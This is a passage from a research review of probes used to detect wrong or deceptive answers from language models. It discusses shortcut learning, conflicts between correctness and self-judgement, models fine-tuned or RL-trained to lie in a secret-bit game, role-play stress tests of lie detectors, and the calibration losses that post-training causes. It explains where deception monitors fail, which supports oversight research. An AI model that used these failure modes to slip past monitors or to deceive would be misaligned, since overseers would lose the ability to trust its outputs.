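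Grading errors affect the PopQA results. When a question contained an ambiguous name, models often asked which person it referred to, and the string matching marked this as wrong. Such replies made up 22% of Llama's PopQA answers and 16% of Qwen's, but only about 1% of their TriviaQA answers. The PopQA test therefore partly measures how a probe happens to score a kind of reply it rarely saw in training.

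Bhandari and colleagues also tested how much of the hidden state a probe needs. They kept only the 64 directions that accounted for most of the variation in Gemma's TriviaQA activations and retrained the probe. It kept 85% of its above-chance performance on TriviaQA and 95% on HaluEval, but only 56% on PopQA. With 16 directions, it still did well on the first two but was no better than chance on PopQA. A developer who simplified a monitor and checked it only on familiar data could therefore remove directions it needs for obscure subjects.

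### Shortcut or different representation

A probe can fail on new data without having learned a shortcut, because the model may represent correctness differently there or not at all. Training a second probe on the new data can help narrow down the cause. If the second probe also fails, a better label for the first would not have helped, because the information is missing or is in a form the probe can't use. If the second probe works, the information is there, but the first probe learned the wrong direction for reading it.

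Probes can learn a shortcut that fails on negated statements. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". The researchers supplied these statements, so the probes were not judging the model's own answers. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were almost perfect on statements without negation but had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones, where they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. A probe that detects whether the city and country belong together would behave this way, because a match makes a statement true without negation and false with it.

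In the middle layers, the same training data produced probes that worked on both types. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along a direction that reverses under negation and how much along one that doesn't. At layer 7 the shares were about 0.38 and 0.1. They were equal by layer 12, and in later layers the direction that doesn't reverse dominated. The label was the same throughout, so the shortcut depended on what else the hidden state contained. This agrees with the earlier argument that a probe has less need for a cue when it can read the intended signal directly.

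Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, ran the second-probe test on a wider range of changes. They altered true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, changing the word order to imitate Yoda from *Star Wars*, translating them into French or Spanish, or negating them. They trained and tested the probes on the altered statements, so the probes didn't have to transfer from the originals. Their nonlinear probe did no worse on negated statements, which confirms that the failures on negation come from the probe's training, not the model's representation.

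The other changes did lower the probes' scores. On a set of simple facts, probes for Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96 with the original wording, and their scores fell as the text became less like ordinary writing. Haller and colleagues measured how unusual the text was by its perplexity, which is high when a model assigns the text low probability. Translation hardly raised perplexity but reduced the scores even more. Because the probes were trained on the altered text, these results suggest a real change in how the model represents the statements rather than a shortcut. Heavy typos may remove information that a human reader would also need, but translation shouldn't.

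An internal label may not solve this problem. Haller and colleagues also tried P(True), in which the model judges whether the statement is true, and its performance fell faster than the probes' as perplexity rose (a slope of −0.64, compared with −0.43 for the linear probe). They did not measure how widely the model's answers vary. If unusual wording makes a model less consistent as well as less accurate, an entropy probe could still give useful warnings.

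### Why truth directions differ between tasks

The results in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* are harder to classify. The researchers trained a linear correctness probe on each of seven datasets covering general knowledge, biology and mathematics. They compared the probes' weight vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. With Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs scored below 0.5, but the probes for TriviaQA and NQ, two sets of general questions, scored above 0.7. More similar probes tended to work better on each other's data, with a correlation of 0.59.

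Each probe worked on its own task, so the information was present in every task. The researchers conclude that the model has several separate representations of truth. However, probes that had learned different shortcuts would also have different weight vectors. If a mathematics probe detects solution length and a biology probe detects question type, their weight vectors will be nearly at right angles even if the model represents correctness the same way in both subjects.

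Two more experiments don't resolve this ambiguity. In one, the researchers used a penalty that sets most of a probe's weights to zero, and found that most pairs of probes shared fewer than 15% of the dimensions they used. In the other, they built a probe for each task by combining the weight vectors from the other six, and it did worse than a probe trained on the task itself. Both results are consistent with truth having a different direction in each task, but a mixture of six shortcuts would also fail to detect correctness on a seventh task. Training a probe on the other six datasets together also gave worse results than training on the task itself, though broader mixtures have helped in other studies.

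In a plot of the hidden states, the points cluster by task, and the difference between right and wrong answers within a cluster is small by comparison. Task identity is therefore one of the easiest things for a probe to read, as it was for the JSON prompts in RAGTruth. A probe trained on correctness labels could plausibly use it as a shortcut.

Whatever the cause, changing the threshold does not repair such a probe. The researchers used conformal prediction, which chooses a threshold from labelled examples to limit a particular kind of error. Here the aim was to accept at most 30% of wrong answers. On an unfamiliar task, probes with the default threshold accepted 34% of wrong answers on average and 52% of right ones. A version of conformal prediction designed for several tasks reduced the share of wrong answers accepted to 9%, but it also reduced the share of right answers accepted to 24%.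 The probe ranked the answers too poorly for any threshold to keep most of the right ones and reject most of the wrong ones.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) offers preliminary evidence that more capable models have consistent truth directions, which weaker ones lack. If so, the differences between tasks might shrink as models improve. Training a probe with the balanced label on each of the seven tasks would test more directly whether shortcuts cause these differences. If the probes' weight vectors pointed in similar directions, shortcuts would explain much of the original difference. If the vectors remained far apart, the model would probably represent correctness differently in each task, and removing shortcuts from the label would not be enough to make a probe transfer.

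## Which label a probe follows when two labels disagree

A correctness probe may have learned to detect the model's own opinion of its answer, even after researchers remove cues such as topic and length, because that opinion correlates with correctness much more closely than those cues do. Suppose a training set contains only right answers that the model endorses and wrong answers that it rejects. The labels "correct" and "endorsed" are then identical, so fitting a probe to either gives the same weights. More examples of the same kind can't show which of the two the probe detects.

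A conflict set contains only cases in which the two labels disagree, so it can show which label a probe follows. Ashuach and colleagues used the same idea when they tested probes on questions that one model got right and another got wrong.

### The human simulator

The problem is older than error monitors. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes it with a thought experiment about an AI system that guards a diamond. A model within the system predicts what a camera will show after a sequence of actions, and people approve the sequences whose predicted video looks good. A thief might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look good. To predict that video correctly, the model must represent the tampering somewhere.

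They consider training a "reporter", which reads the model's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A probe does much the same job on a smaller scale. People can supply training answers only for situations they understand, and two different reporters would fit those answers equally well:

- The direct translator converts the model's own representation of events into an answer.
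- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

If the people labelling the examples make no mistakes, both reporters have the same training loss. They differ only when a video would fool a person, which is when the developer most needs the reporter. If the labels contain mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

Similarly, when a grader makes mistakes, an error monitor that predicts the grader's verdict has an advantage over one that detects whether the answer is right.

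### Quirky models

The thought experiment doesn't show which reporter training would produce. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested a version of the question in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets. Each fine-tuned model answered correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and made a systematic mistake when the name was "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, the first digit of the sum was increased by one for Bob.

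They then trained linear probes on Alice's prompts, where the right answer and the model's output are the same. They point out that one could equally well describe this training as a search for the truth or for what the model will say. Bob's prompts are the conflict set, where the right answer and the model's output differ.

In the middle layers, the probes usually tracked the truth. The best method used the hidden states after both possible answers had been added to the prompt, much as Bhandari and colleagues later did with "True" and "False". Mallen and colleagues compared it with a floor, from a probe trained on Bob's labels, and a ceiling, from a probe trained and tested on Alice's prompts. It closed 89% of the gap between them. When they trained it only on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, it closed 75% of the gap, or an AUROC of about 0.79 between a floor of 0.53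 and a ceiling of 0.87.

In later layers, the probes became less predictable and sometimes tracked the output. The truth could still be decoded, since a probe trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts scored 0.86 at the last layer, almost the same as for Alice. So the choice of layer affected which of two indistinguishable labels a probe tracked.

The results also varied by task. On Bob's hard questions, the best method recovered between 40% and 92% of the gap between floor and ceiling, excluding two datasets where that gap was too small for a useful comparison. The researchers had trained these models to give the right answers to Alice, so the models had those answers available. The results may not apply to ordinary wrong answers, where the model may not have a better one.

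### Correctness and self-judgement

Lu tested ordinary wrong answers, with the model's judgement of its own answers as the label competing with correctness. Four models answered mathematics problems and questions about which actor played a character in a film. Lu sampled eight answers to each question and kept only questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. Lu then asked the model to judge one right and one wrong answer to each question, and kept the pair only if both judgements were confident.

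This gives four groups of answers. The counts below are for Qwen2.5-7B in mathematics.

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | A: 2,139 | B: 168 |
| Wrong | C: 1,719 | D: 588 |

Groups B and C are the conflict set. A correctness probe should score B higher than C, while a self-judgement probe should score C higher than B.

Lu used mean-difference directions instead of logistic regression. To find such a direction, one averages the hidden states in each group and subtracts one average from another. An answer's score is the product of its hidden state with that direction. Writing A, B, C and D for the four average hidden states, the two main directions are

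self-judgement direction = ½[(A − B) + (C − D)]

correctness direction = ½[(A − C) + (B − D)]

The first compares endorsed with rejected answers, giving equal weight to right and wrong ones. The second compares right with wrong answers, giving equal weight to endorsed and rejected ones.

Lu computed a third direction without using self-judgement, by subtracting the average for all wrong answers from the average for all right ones. This is the closest of the three to an ordinary correctness probe. Lu fitted each direction on one subject and tested it on conflicts from the other, averaging the AUROC over layers between 40% and 80% of the way through the model.

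| Model | Fitted on → tested on | Correctness labels only: ranks C above B | Self-judgement direction: predicts self-judgement | Correctness direction: predicts correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths → films | 0.722 | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| | Films → maths | 0.653 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths → films | 0.794 | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| | Films → maths | 0.567 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Maths → films | 0.721 | 0.708 | 0.286 |
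| | Films → maths | 0.788 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Maths → films | 0.874 | 0.928 | 0.167 |
| | Films → maths | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

In all eight tests, the direction fitted only on correctness labels failed to transfer, ranking wrong answers the model had endorsed above correct answers it had rejected. The self-judgement direction transferred every time. Correctness and self-judgement labels are opposites on the conflict set, so a direction that scores 0.300 for predicting correctness scores 0.700 for predicting self-judgement.

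The pattern also held when Lu applied the directions to MMLU and TruthfulQA without refitting them. Across 16 tests, the self-judgement direction scored 0.544 to 0.823 and the correctness direction 0.206 to 0.487. In the main tests, adjusting for response probability and length did not remove the difference between the two directions.

#### How self-judgement gets into a correctness probe

Part of the explanation is that Qwen endorses 93% of its right answers and 75% of its wrong ones in the counts above. Subtracting the average hidden state for wrong answers from the average for right answers therefore also captures some of the difference in endorsement. If correctness and self-judgement each shift the hidden state by a fixed amount, the result is the correctness direction plus 0.18 times the self-judgement direction.

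This can't be the whole explanation. The correctness direction gives endorsed and rejected answers equal weight, which should remove the mixture, yet it also ranked the conflicts by self-judgement. A yes/no judgement may be too coarse. If the model endorses its right answers with a probability of 0.95 and its wrong ones with 0.75, A − C still contains a difference in how strongly the model endorses them, which balancing the data by a yes/no label would not remove.

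The usual test of a correctness probe wouldn't reveal the problem. On the film questions, Qwen2.5-7B endorses 84% of its right answers and 41% of its wrong ones. A probe that perfectly detected only self-judgement would therefore separate right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.72, and a developer could easily mistake it for a moderately good correctness probe.

#### Limits of the self-judgement result

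Despite its low scores, the correctness direction does contain some information about correctness. When Lu analysed all four groups together, right answers scored higher in every test than wrong answers with the same self-judgement. But self-judgement affected the score two to four times as much. The smaller effect doesn't show up in a conflict set because the set contains only answers on which the two effects oppose each other.

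After selection, 2,307 of the 5,549 mathematics problems remained for Qwen2.5-7B and only 362 for OLMo-3-7B. Because the questions were selected, the results can't show how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use, or how much the conflicts would lower a deployed monitor's AUROC.

The wrong answers that the model endorsed also may not be confident errors, meaning wrong answers it gives consistently. In eight samples per question, the model gave at least one right and one wrong answer to every question in the experiment, so the semantic entropy over each question's samples would be at least 0.38 nats. An entropy probe might therefore flag many of these questions.

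Finally, Lu tested only mean-difference directions, on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Logistic regression, which Kossen and colleagues used, can reduce the weight on a direction that varies for reasons unrelated to the label, so it might separate correctness from self-judgement better. A nonlinear probe might too. With Llama-3.1-8B in mathematics, even the mean-difference direction predicted correctness on held-out questions from the same subject where the two labels disagreed, with an AUROC of 0.693. It failed in the other seven within-subject tests.

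### Truth and the prescribed answer

Correctness and self-judgement usually agree. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies the extreme case, in which two labels agree on every training example. The experiment is a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit (0 or 1) and a user asks for it. The model should tell the truth to a user who claims to be an ally and give the opposite answer to one who claims to be a rival. In the main version, the prompt also assigns a random letter to each answer, so that a probe can't succeed by learning which letter the model will write.

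The true bit and the prescribed answer are identical with allies and opposite with rivals. Training a probe on allies is therefore the same calculation whichever of the two is used as the label.

It follows that the probe's two AUROCs on rivals must add up to one. Let s₁ be the score of a random trial whose true bit is 1, and s₀ the score of one whose true bit is 0. Then

AUROC for the true bit = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½P(s₁ = s₀)

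Replacing the true bit with the prescribed answer swaps the two groups, so

AUROC for the prescribed answer = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½P(s₁ = s₀)

The two scores add up to 1 because together they cover every possible outcome exactly once. A probe that scores 0.006 for truth therefore scores 0.994 for the prescribed answer, whatever the model has learned.

Jayabahu observed this score with Gemma-2-9B, after reinforcement learning had taught it to lie to every rival. At the last layer, probes trained only on allies averaged 0.006 for the true bit across three training runs, while probes trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same test trials. A linear probe could therefore still read the true bit, though a researcher who saw only the first number might conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth or had hidden it.

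The second probe was trained on about 700 examples instead of 350, and these included rival trials labeled with the true bit. Jayabahu did not compare training sets of equal size, so the experiment doesn't measure how much each change contributed. The extra examples alone probably don't explain the difference, because the two labels would still have been identical in a larger set of ally trials.

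#### When the probe reads the truth anyway

The proof doesn't establish which label a probe will track. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the secret bit was. For these models, probes trained only on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969, respectively, for the true bit. In the models whose probes failed at the last layer, the same kind of probe usually scored 1.000 at some earlier layer. In the quirky models, too, middle layers tracked the truth more reliably than later ones.

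A more important limit is that the secret bit is written in the prompt. The successful probe may only be detecting a copy of that text, whereas an error monitor has to detect something nobody has written down.

Jayabahu partly addressed this with prompts that require the model to work out the bit from two quantities and a comparison rule. On a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to deceive rivals, a probe trained on both groups stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers. When the prompt stated the bit, the probe could read it by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was reading the result of a computation. However, this version didn't reproduce the main experiment, because no model was reliable at both answering allies and lying to rivals.

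### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers often train a new probe for each prompt or model and compare the scores. Jayabahu found that this can create differences that a single probe doesn't show. The experiment gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 different instructions about how to treat rivals, without changing the model's weights. One instruction served as a reference, and the other 14 were used to compare two procedures:

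- A refitted probe was trained again on ally trials with each instruction.
- A frozen probe was trained once, on ally trials with the reference instruction, and applied to the rest unchanged.

On rival trials, the refitted probes scored from 0.080 to 1.000 for the true bit, and the frozen probe scored from 0.875 to 1.000. The gap was largest for one instruction, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 on rival trials and the frozen probe scored 0.986, although both classified every held-out ally trial correctly.

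Both probes received identical activations from the model, so the gap came entirely from the difference in their weights. Neither the probes' perfect performance on familiar examples nor the model's behaviour revealed this gap. Two instructions led the model to lie at nearly the same rate, on 80.3% and 80.5% of rival trials, but their refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

Freezing a probe is sometimes worse than refitting it. Jayabahu took probes trained on prompts that stated the bit, for both allies and rivals, and applied them to prompts where the model had to infer it. For one Gemma model, the frozen probes' score fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000 by layer 24. The two procedures test different things, so a developer whose monitor starts failing after a model update needs to try both.

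### Lie detectors under role-play

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the same ambiguity in probes that other researchers had already published. They asked Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B factual questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a citizen of the *Star Trek* universe. They kept 1,486 questions on which all three models answered correctly as the assistant and incorrectly as the character. This gave 8,916 responses, which a person reviewed.

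They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as the default assistant, even if it fits the beliefs of the character the model is playing. This choice affects which labels are correct for a deception monitor. It is less of a problem for an error monitor, because the character's answer is also factually wrong.

In the first test, the system prompt alone reveals the label, since every false answer comes from a character and every true one from the assistant. The second test therefore put both answers after the character's prompt. Three further tests each set truth against one other property:

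- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains a game that rewards wrong answers, so the model considers another wrong answer more likely than the right one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt introduces a character, Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but doesn't ask the model to express her belief.
- **Compliance.** The prompt demands a particular format, such as square brackets. For 7 + 6, the right answer breaks the rule, "(13)", and the wrong one obeys it, "[11]".

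The table compares eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, by their AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones with Llama.

| Training examples | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| True and false statements, chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
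| True statements after honest or untruthful instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| A similar contrast, fitted by logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
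| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes did well with the original prompts, but several did much worse when both answers followed the same character prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328. The same probe scored 0.991 when the researchers put both answers after the assistant's prompt, so the drop did not come only from giving the model an answer it hadn't written in that context.

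On the compliance test, every earlier probe except one scored below 0.4 with Llama. The exception scored 0.956, but it ranked answers in the wrong order on other tests, so this score is not good evidence that it detects truth. In many training sets, the model is also doing what it normally should when it answers honestly, and the probes seem to have partly learned to detect that behavior instead of honesty.

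#### Which labels the earlier probes used

These results are only partly about external correctness labels. Two of the probes were trained entirely on true statements, with labels that recorded whether the instructions had asked for honesty, so the labels contained no information about whether a statement was true. Others compared "yes" and "no" answers to a single question.

With Llama, the two probes whose scores dropped least when the prompts were made the same were among those trained on labels that depended on what the answer said. One was trained on true and false statements in chat format, and the other on truthful and false replies to the same prompt. The probe trained on replies also scored well on both Gemma models (0.934 and 0.955). The probe trained on statements fell to 0.215 on Gemma 4, so content-based labels alone did not make a probe reliable.

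#### Adding conflicts to the training data

von Klinski and colleagues' new probe keeps the external label and adds conflicts to its training data. In the extra examples, the system prompt tells the model to answer "No" and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The probe sees both possible answers, and the label marks "Yes" as honest even though it disobeys the instruction and is much less likely. Neither compliance nor likelihood can then predict the label throughout the training set.

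An ablation supports this explanation. The researchers added forced-opposite questions to the training data of the probe for statements in chat format, keeping the original two topics. The probe's score with the same character prompt rose from 0.885 to 0.975, and its compliance score rose from 0.105 to 1.000. The role-play improvement is more informative than the perfect compliance score, which is unsurprising because the new examples directly target that confusion, while none of the training examples used the 15 characters.

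Some failures remain unexplained. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three special tests but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Some other difference between these answers must have caused the low score. The new probe was also weaker in some cases, such as the Harry Potter character on Gemma 3, where its AUROC was 0.693.

Which labels a probe confuses depends on the model as well as the training data. The probe trained on truthful and false replies to the same prompt scored 0.032 on compliance for Llama, 0.989 for Gemma 3 and 0.355 for Gemma 4. A developer who finds that a set of labels works on one model would have to repeat the conflict tests on another.

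### How far external labels produce truth monitors

An external label marks whether each training answer is correct, but it doesn't determine which property of the hidden state the probe uses to predict correctness. Whether training on external labels produces a truth monitor therefore depends on the model, the layer and the cases in the training set where the two labels disagree.

Adding conflicts worked well in the secret-bit game and the role-play tests, but in both the model had access to the truth. In the game, the prompt stated the bit or gave the information needed to infer it. In the role-play tests, von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions the models could answer correctly as the assistant. These experiments show that a probe can detect when a model's output departs from information the model has, but not that it can detect a mistake the model would also make as the assistant,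 which is the usual task of an error monitor.

Lu's experiment is closer to that task, and its results are worse for external labels. Training on correctness should have one clear advantage over training on an internal target, because the label marks a wrong answer as wrong even when the model endorses it. If the probe ranks such answers as if they were right, the developer loses much of that advantage despite having obtained an answer key. A probe trained directly on self-judgement would make the same mistake, but its labels would at least be easy to obtain and clear in meaning.

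There is also evidence that correctness labels can teach a probe to do more than reproduce the model's verdict. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked 15 models to judge fixed claims and compared their yes/no outputs with linear probes on their activations. They set the thresholds so that outputs and probes accepted the same share of claims. Two models' outputs both accepted a false claim 13.3% of the time, while their probes both did so 9.1% of the time. The improvement came from the probes' higher accuracy, which would have been impossible if they had only reproduced the outputs.

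This is compatible with Lu, because Gorbett and colleagues trained and tested these probes on the same datasets. A probe might use a correctness signal that works within one dataset and still depend mainly on the model's self-judgement on another. A hidden state may also contain a finer judgement than a yes or no can express, in which case the probe could improve on the model's output by reading that judgement more precisely.

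Truth and endorsement can lie along different directions. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained one probe to separate true from false statements and another to separate falsehoods that people of a past era believed from other falsehoods. The two directions were nearly at right angles. But endorsing a belief as part of a role may differ from judging one's own answer, and the truth probe may have responded to how likely or coherent a statement was.

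To tell which label a particular monitor follows, we need enough conflicts, or examples where the labels disagree, and these may be rare. If two labels agree on a share γ of examples, finding n conflicts takes about n/(1 − γ) examples. Jayabahu uses 25 conflicts as a bare minimum, which means 500 examples when the labels agree 95% of the time and 2,500 when they agree 99% of the time. Even then, one kind of conflict may be scarce. Only 168 of the 4,614 mathematics answers that Lu kept for Qwen2.5-7B were right answers that the model rejected, so collecting 25 of them would take nearly 700 answers selected the same way.

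## When uncertainty fails to track error

A correctness probe can track the model's confidence in its own answer even though its labels come from outside the model. A semantic entropy probe has no external labels, so its usefulness as an error detector depends on premise 4, that the model is more uncertain when it is wrong. How well this holds depends on the model's training and on the questions people ask.

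### Calibration over meanings

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) define a kind of calibration that fits semantic entropy closely in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sample many answers to a question, group them by meaning, and call the share of answers in the largest group the model's semantic confidence. A model is semantically calibrated on a dataset if the accuracy of its most common answer matches its semantic confidence at every confidence level. For example, that answer should be right 70% of the time on questions where the model's confidence is 70%.

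A calibrated model's uncertainty predicts its errors as long as its confidence varies between questions. Suppose a calibrated model is 90% confident on half the questions and 50% confident on the rest. The low-confidence half produces 83% of the wrong answers but only 36% of the right ones, and confidence separates wrong from right with an AUROC of 0.74. If the model instead gets only 60% of the 90%-confidence questions right, the AUROC drops to 0.55.

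Overconfidence harms a monitor much less when it is uniform than when it affects only some questions. If a model is right 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence and 30% of the time when it reports 50%, it is overconfident by 20 points at both levels, but the AUROC is still 0.70.

Calibration also limits the number of confident errors. Among questions where a calibrated model's confidence is at least 90%, no more than 10% of its most common answers can be wrong. Without calibration there is no such limit, and a better probe doesn't create one. Even a perfect uncertainty monitor gives the same score to every answer with the same uncertainty, so among questions with zero entropy it ranks right and wrong answers no better than chance.

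This limits how far a system can reduce its error rate by withholding uncertain answers. If 15% of the zero-entropy answers are wrong, and answers with higher entropy are wrong more often, the system can't get its error rate below 15%, however few questions it answers.

An entropy estimate of zero doesn't mean the model is completely certain, because the estimate comes from only a few samples. If a model gives one answer 95% of the time, ten samples will all match about 60% of the time. More samples would distinguish such questions from ones the model always answers the same way, but would not help detect errors the model makes every time.

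### Why pretraining tends to produce calibration

Nobody trains a base model (one that has only learned to predict text) to be calibrated over meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that it happens anyway because miscalibration leaves an easy improvement in the training loss. Take the questions on which the model has confidence c but is right with frequency a. Multiply the probability of every answer in the largest group by e^τ, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The average log loss on those questions changes by

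ln(1 − c + c·e^τ) − aτ

At τ = 0 the slope of this expression is c − a, so a small change in τ can lower the loss unless c equals a. With c = 0.7 and a = 0.6, the best τ is −0.44, which lowers the loss by 0.023 nats per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type would reduce its loss.

The remaining steps are a conjecture, supported by weaker proofs and experiments. The conjecture assumes that pretraining finds improvements that are easy for the model to learn. This adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will spread over different meanings. Otherwise the model can't tell which questions need the adjustment.

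An entropy probe at the end of the question needs much the same information, so premises 1 and 4 should tend to hold or fail together in base models. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this link by fine-tuning small adapters on Qwen2.5 base models to predict the spread of each model's answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The models that learned to do this well were also better calibrated. But an adapter can change the model's computation, so it may succeed where a linear probe fails.

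In more than 650 evaluations, researchers drew 50 answers per question from models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated on both trivia and mathematics when they answered directly, and the small ones did about as well as the large ones. This is good support for premise 4, but only for base models, which few people use directly.

The models were poorly calibrated in mathematics when they reasoned step by step. On grade-school problems, the base models' most common answer was almost always right, but it often led the alternatives by only a modest margin, so an entropy monitor would raise many false alarms. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on those problems, but they were overconfident on competition-level ones. A threshold that suits one set would therefore be wrong for the other.

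Even a base model's calibration depends on the dataset. Suppose a model has 80% confidence on every history and law question, and is right on 95% of the history questions and 65% of the law questions. With equal numbers of each, it is perfectly calibrated on the mixture but not on either subject. A user who asks only about law can't tell from the model's confidence that it is less accurate there. Nakkiran and colleagues note that their argument requires the model to be close to optimal on each test dataset separately, which becomes less plausible as the questions get further from the training text.

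### What post-training does to uncertainty

Most deployed models are trained further with rewards for good answers, which changes the incentive to spread probability over several answers. Suppose a model has two candidate answers, with a 60% and a 40% chance of being right. Under log loss, its best policy is to give them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, sampling in those proportions earns 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 on average, while always giving the likelier answer earns 0.6. The reward therefore favours removing the disagreement that semantic entropy measures, although the model has learned nothing new about the question. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) also reports that reward maximisation tends to put much of a model's probability on single outputs.

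The experimental results are mostly consistent. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a version that also went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This difference follows from their argument, because fine-tuning on examples uses the same log loss as pretraining. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports a similar effect from reinforcement learning on mathematics. Training Qwen3-8B with rewards for correct final answers raised its confidence even when it was wrong, and a measure of its calibration error on competition problems rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

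*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured the consequence for semantic entropy by counting the TruthfulQA questions on which all ten samples formed a single group. This happened on 1.0% of questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the post-trained version. Semantic entropy is always zero on such questions, so it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities still scored 0.60 on them in Liu's main test.

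The size of this effect is uncertain because Liu grouped answers by shared word pairs. A base model that rewords the same answer ten times could look diverse by this measure, which would exaggerate the difference. In the main test, all the answers to a question fell into a single group for 40% of questions when grouped by word pairs and 79% when grouped by similarity in meaning.

Something in Qwen's training other than DPO probably accounts for most of its 28.5% rate, though Liu attributes the rate to DPO. In the Mistral family, the rate rose only from 1.5% before DPO to 4.0% after it, and a Llama model trained with both DPO and reinforcement learning had a rate of 0.5%. A developer would have to measure the rate for each model because it can't be inferred from the name of the training method.

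Raising the temperature may not undo the effects of training. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained with human feedback looked badly miscalibrated on three tests, and that dividing its log probabilities by 2.5 largely fixed this. They warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that this correction could not remove. Liu's results fit the warning better, because sampling at a temperature of 1.5 instead of 1 reduced the share of questions with a single group of answers only from 40% to 38%.

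Developers can also reward a model for stating a confidence that matches its accuracy. The monitor can then predict that stated confidence, but the training may not make sampled answers more varied, so it doesn't necessarily help a semantic entropy probe. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that poorly designed rewards made models less accurate than training for accuracy alone, mostly on harder questions. Self-judgement is also hard to rely on, because instruction-tuned models tend to be overconfident when they assess their own answers, according to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026).

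### Confident errors in larger models

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. The researchers drew 15 samples per question at a temperature of 0.5 and called an error self-consistent if every sample had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer.

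Reducing inconsistent errors but not self-consistent ones lowers p, the share of wrong answers with high uncertainty, even if the model's overall accuracy improves. Suppose a small model makes inconsistent errors on 30% of questions and self-consistent errors on 8%, while a larger model makes them on 10% and 8%. Then p falls from 0.79 to 0.56. If 20% of right answers are uncertain in both models, a monitor that perfectly separates high from low uncertainty has an AUROC for detecting wrong answers of 0.79 on the small model and 0.68 on the larger one.

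Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on each kind of error separately. The ranges below cover four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two datasets, TriviaQA and SciQ (science questions). The correctness probes are small neural networks trained and tested on the same kind of error.

| Detector | AUROC, self-consistent errors | AUROC, inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy from samples | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
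| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Correctness probe, familiar dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Correctness probe, other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
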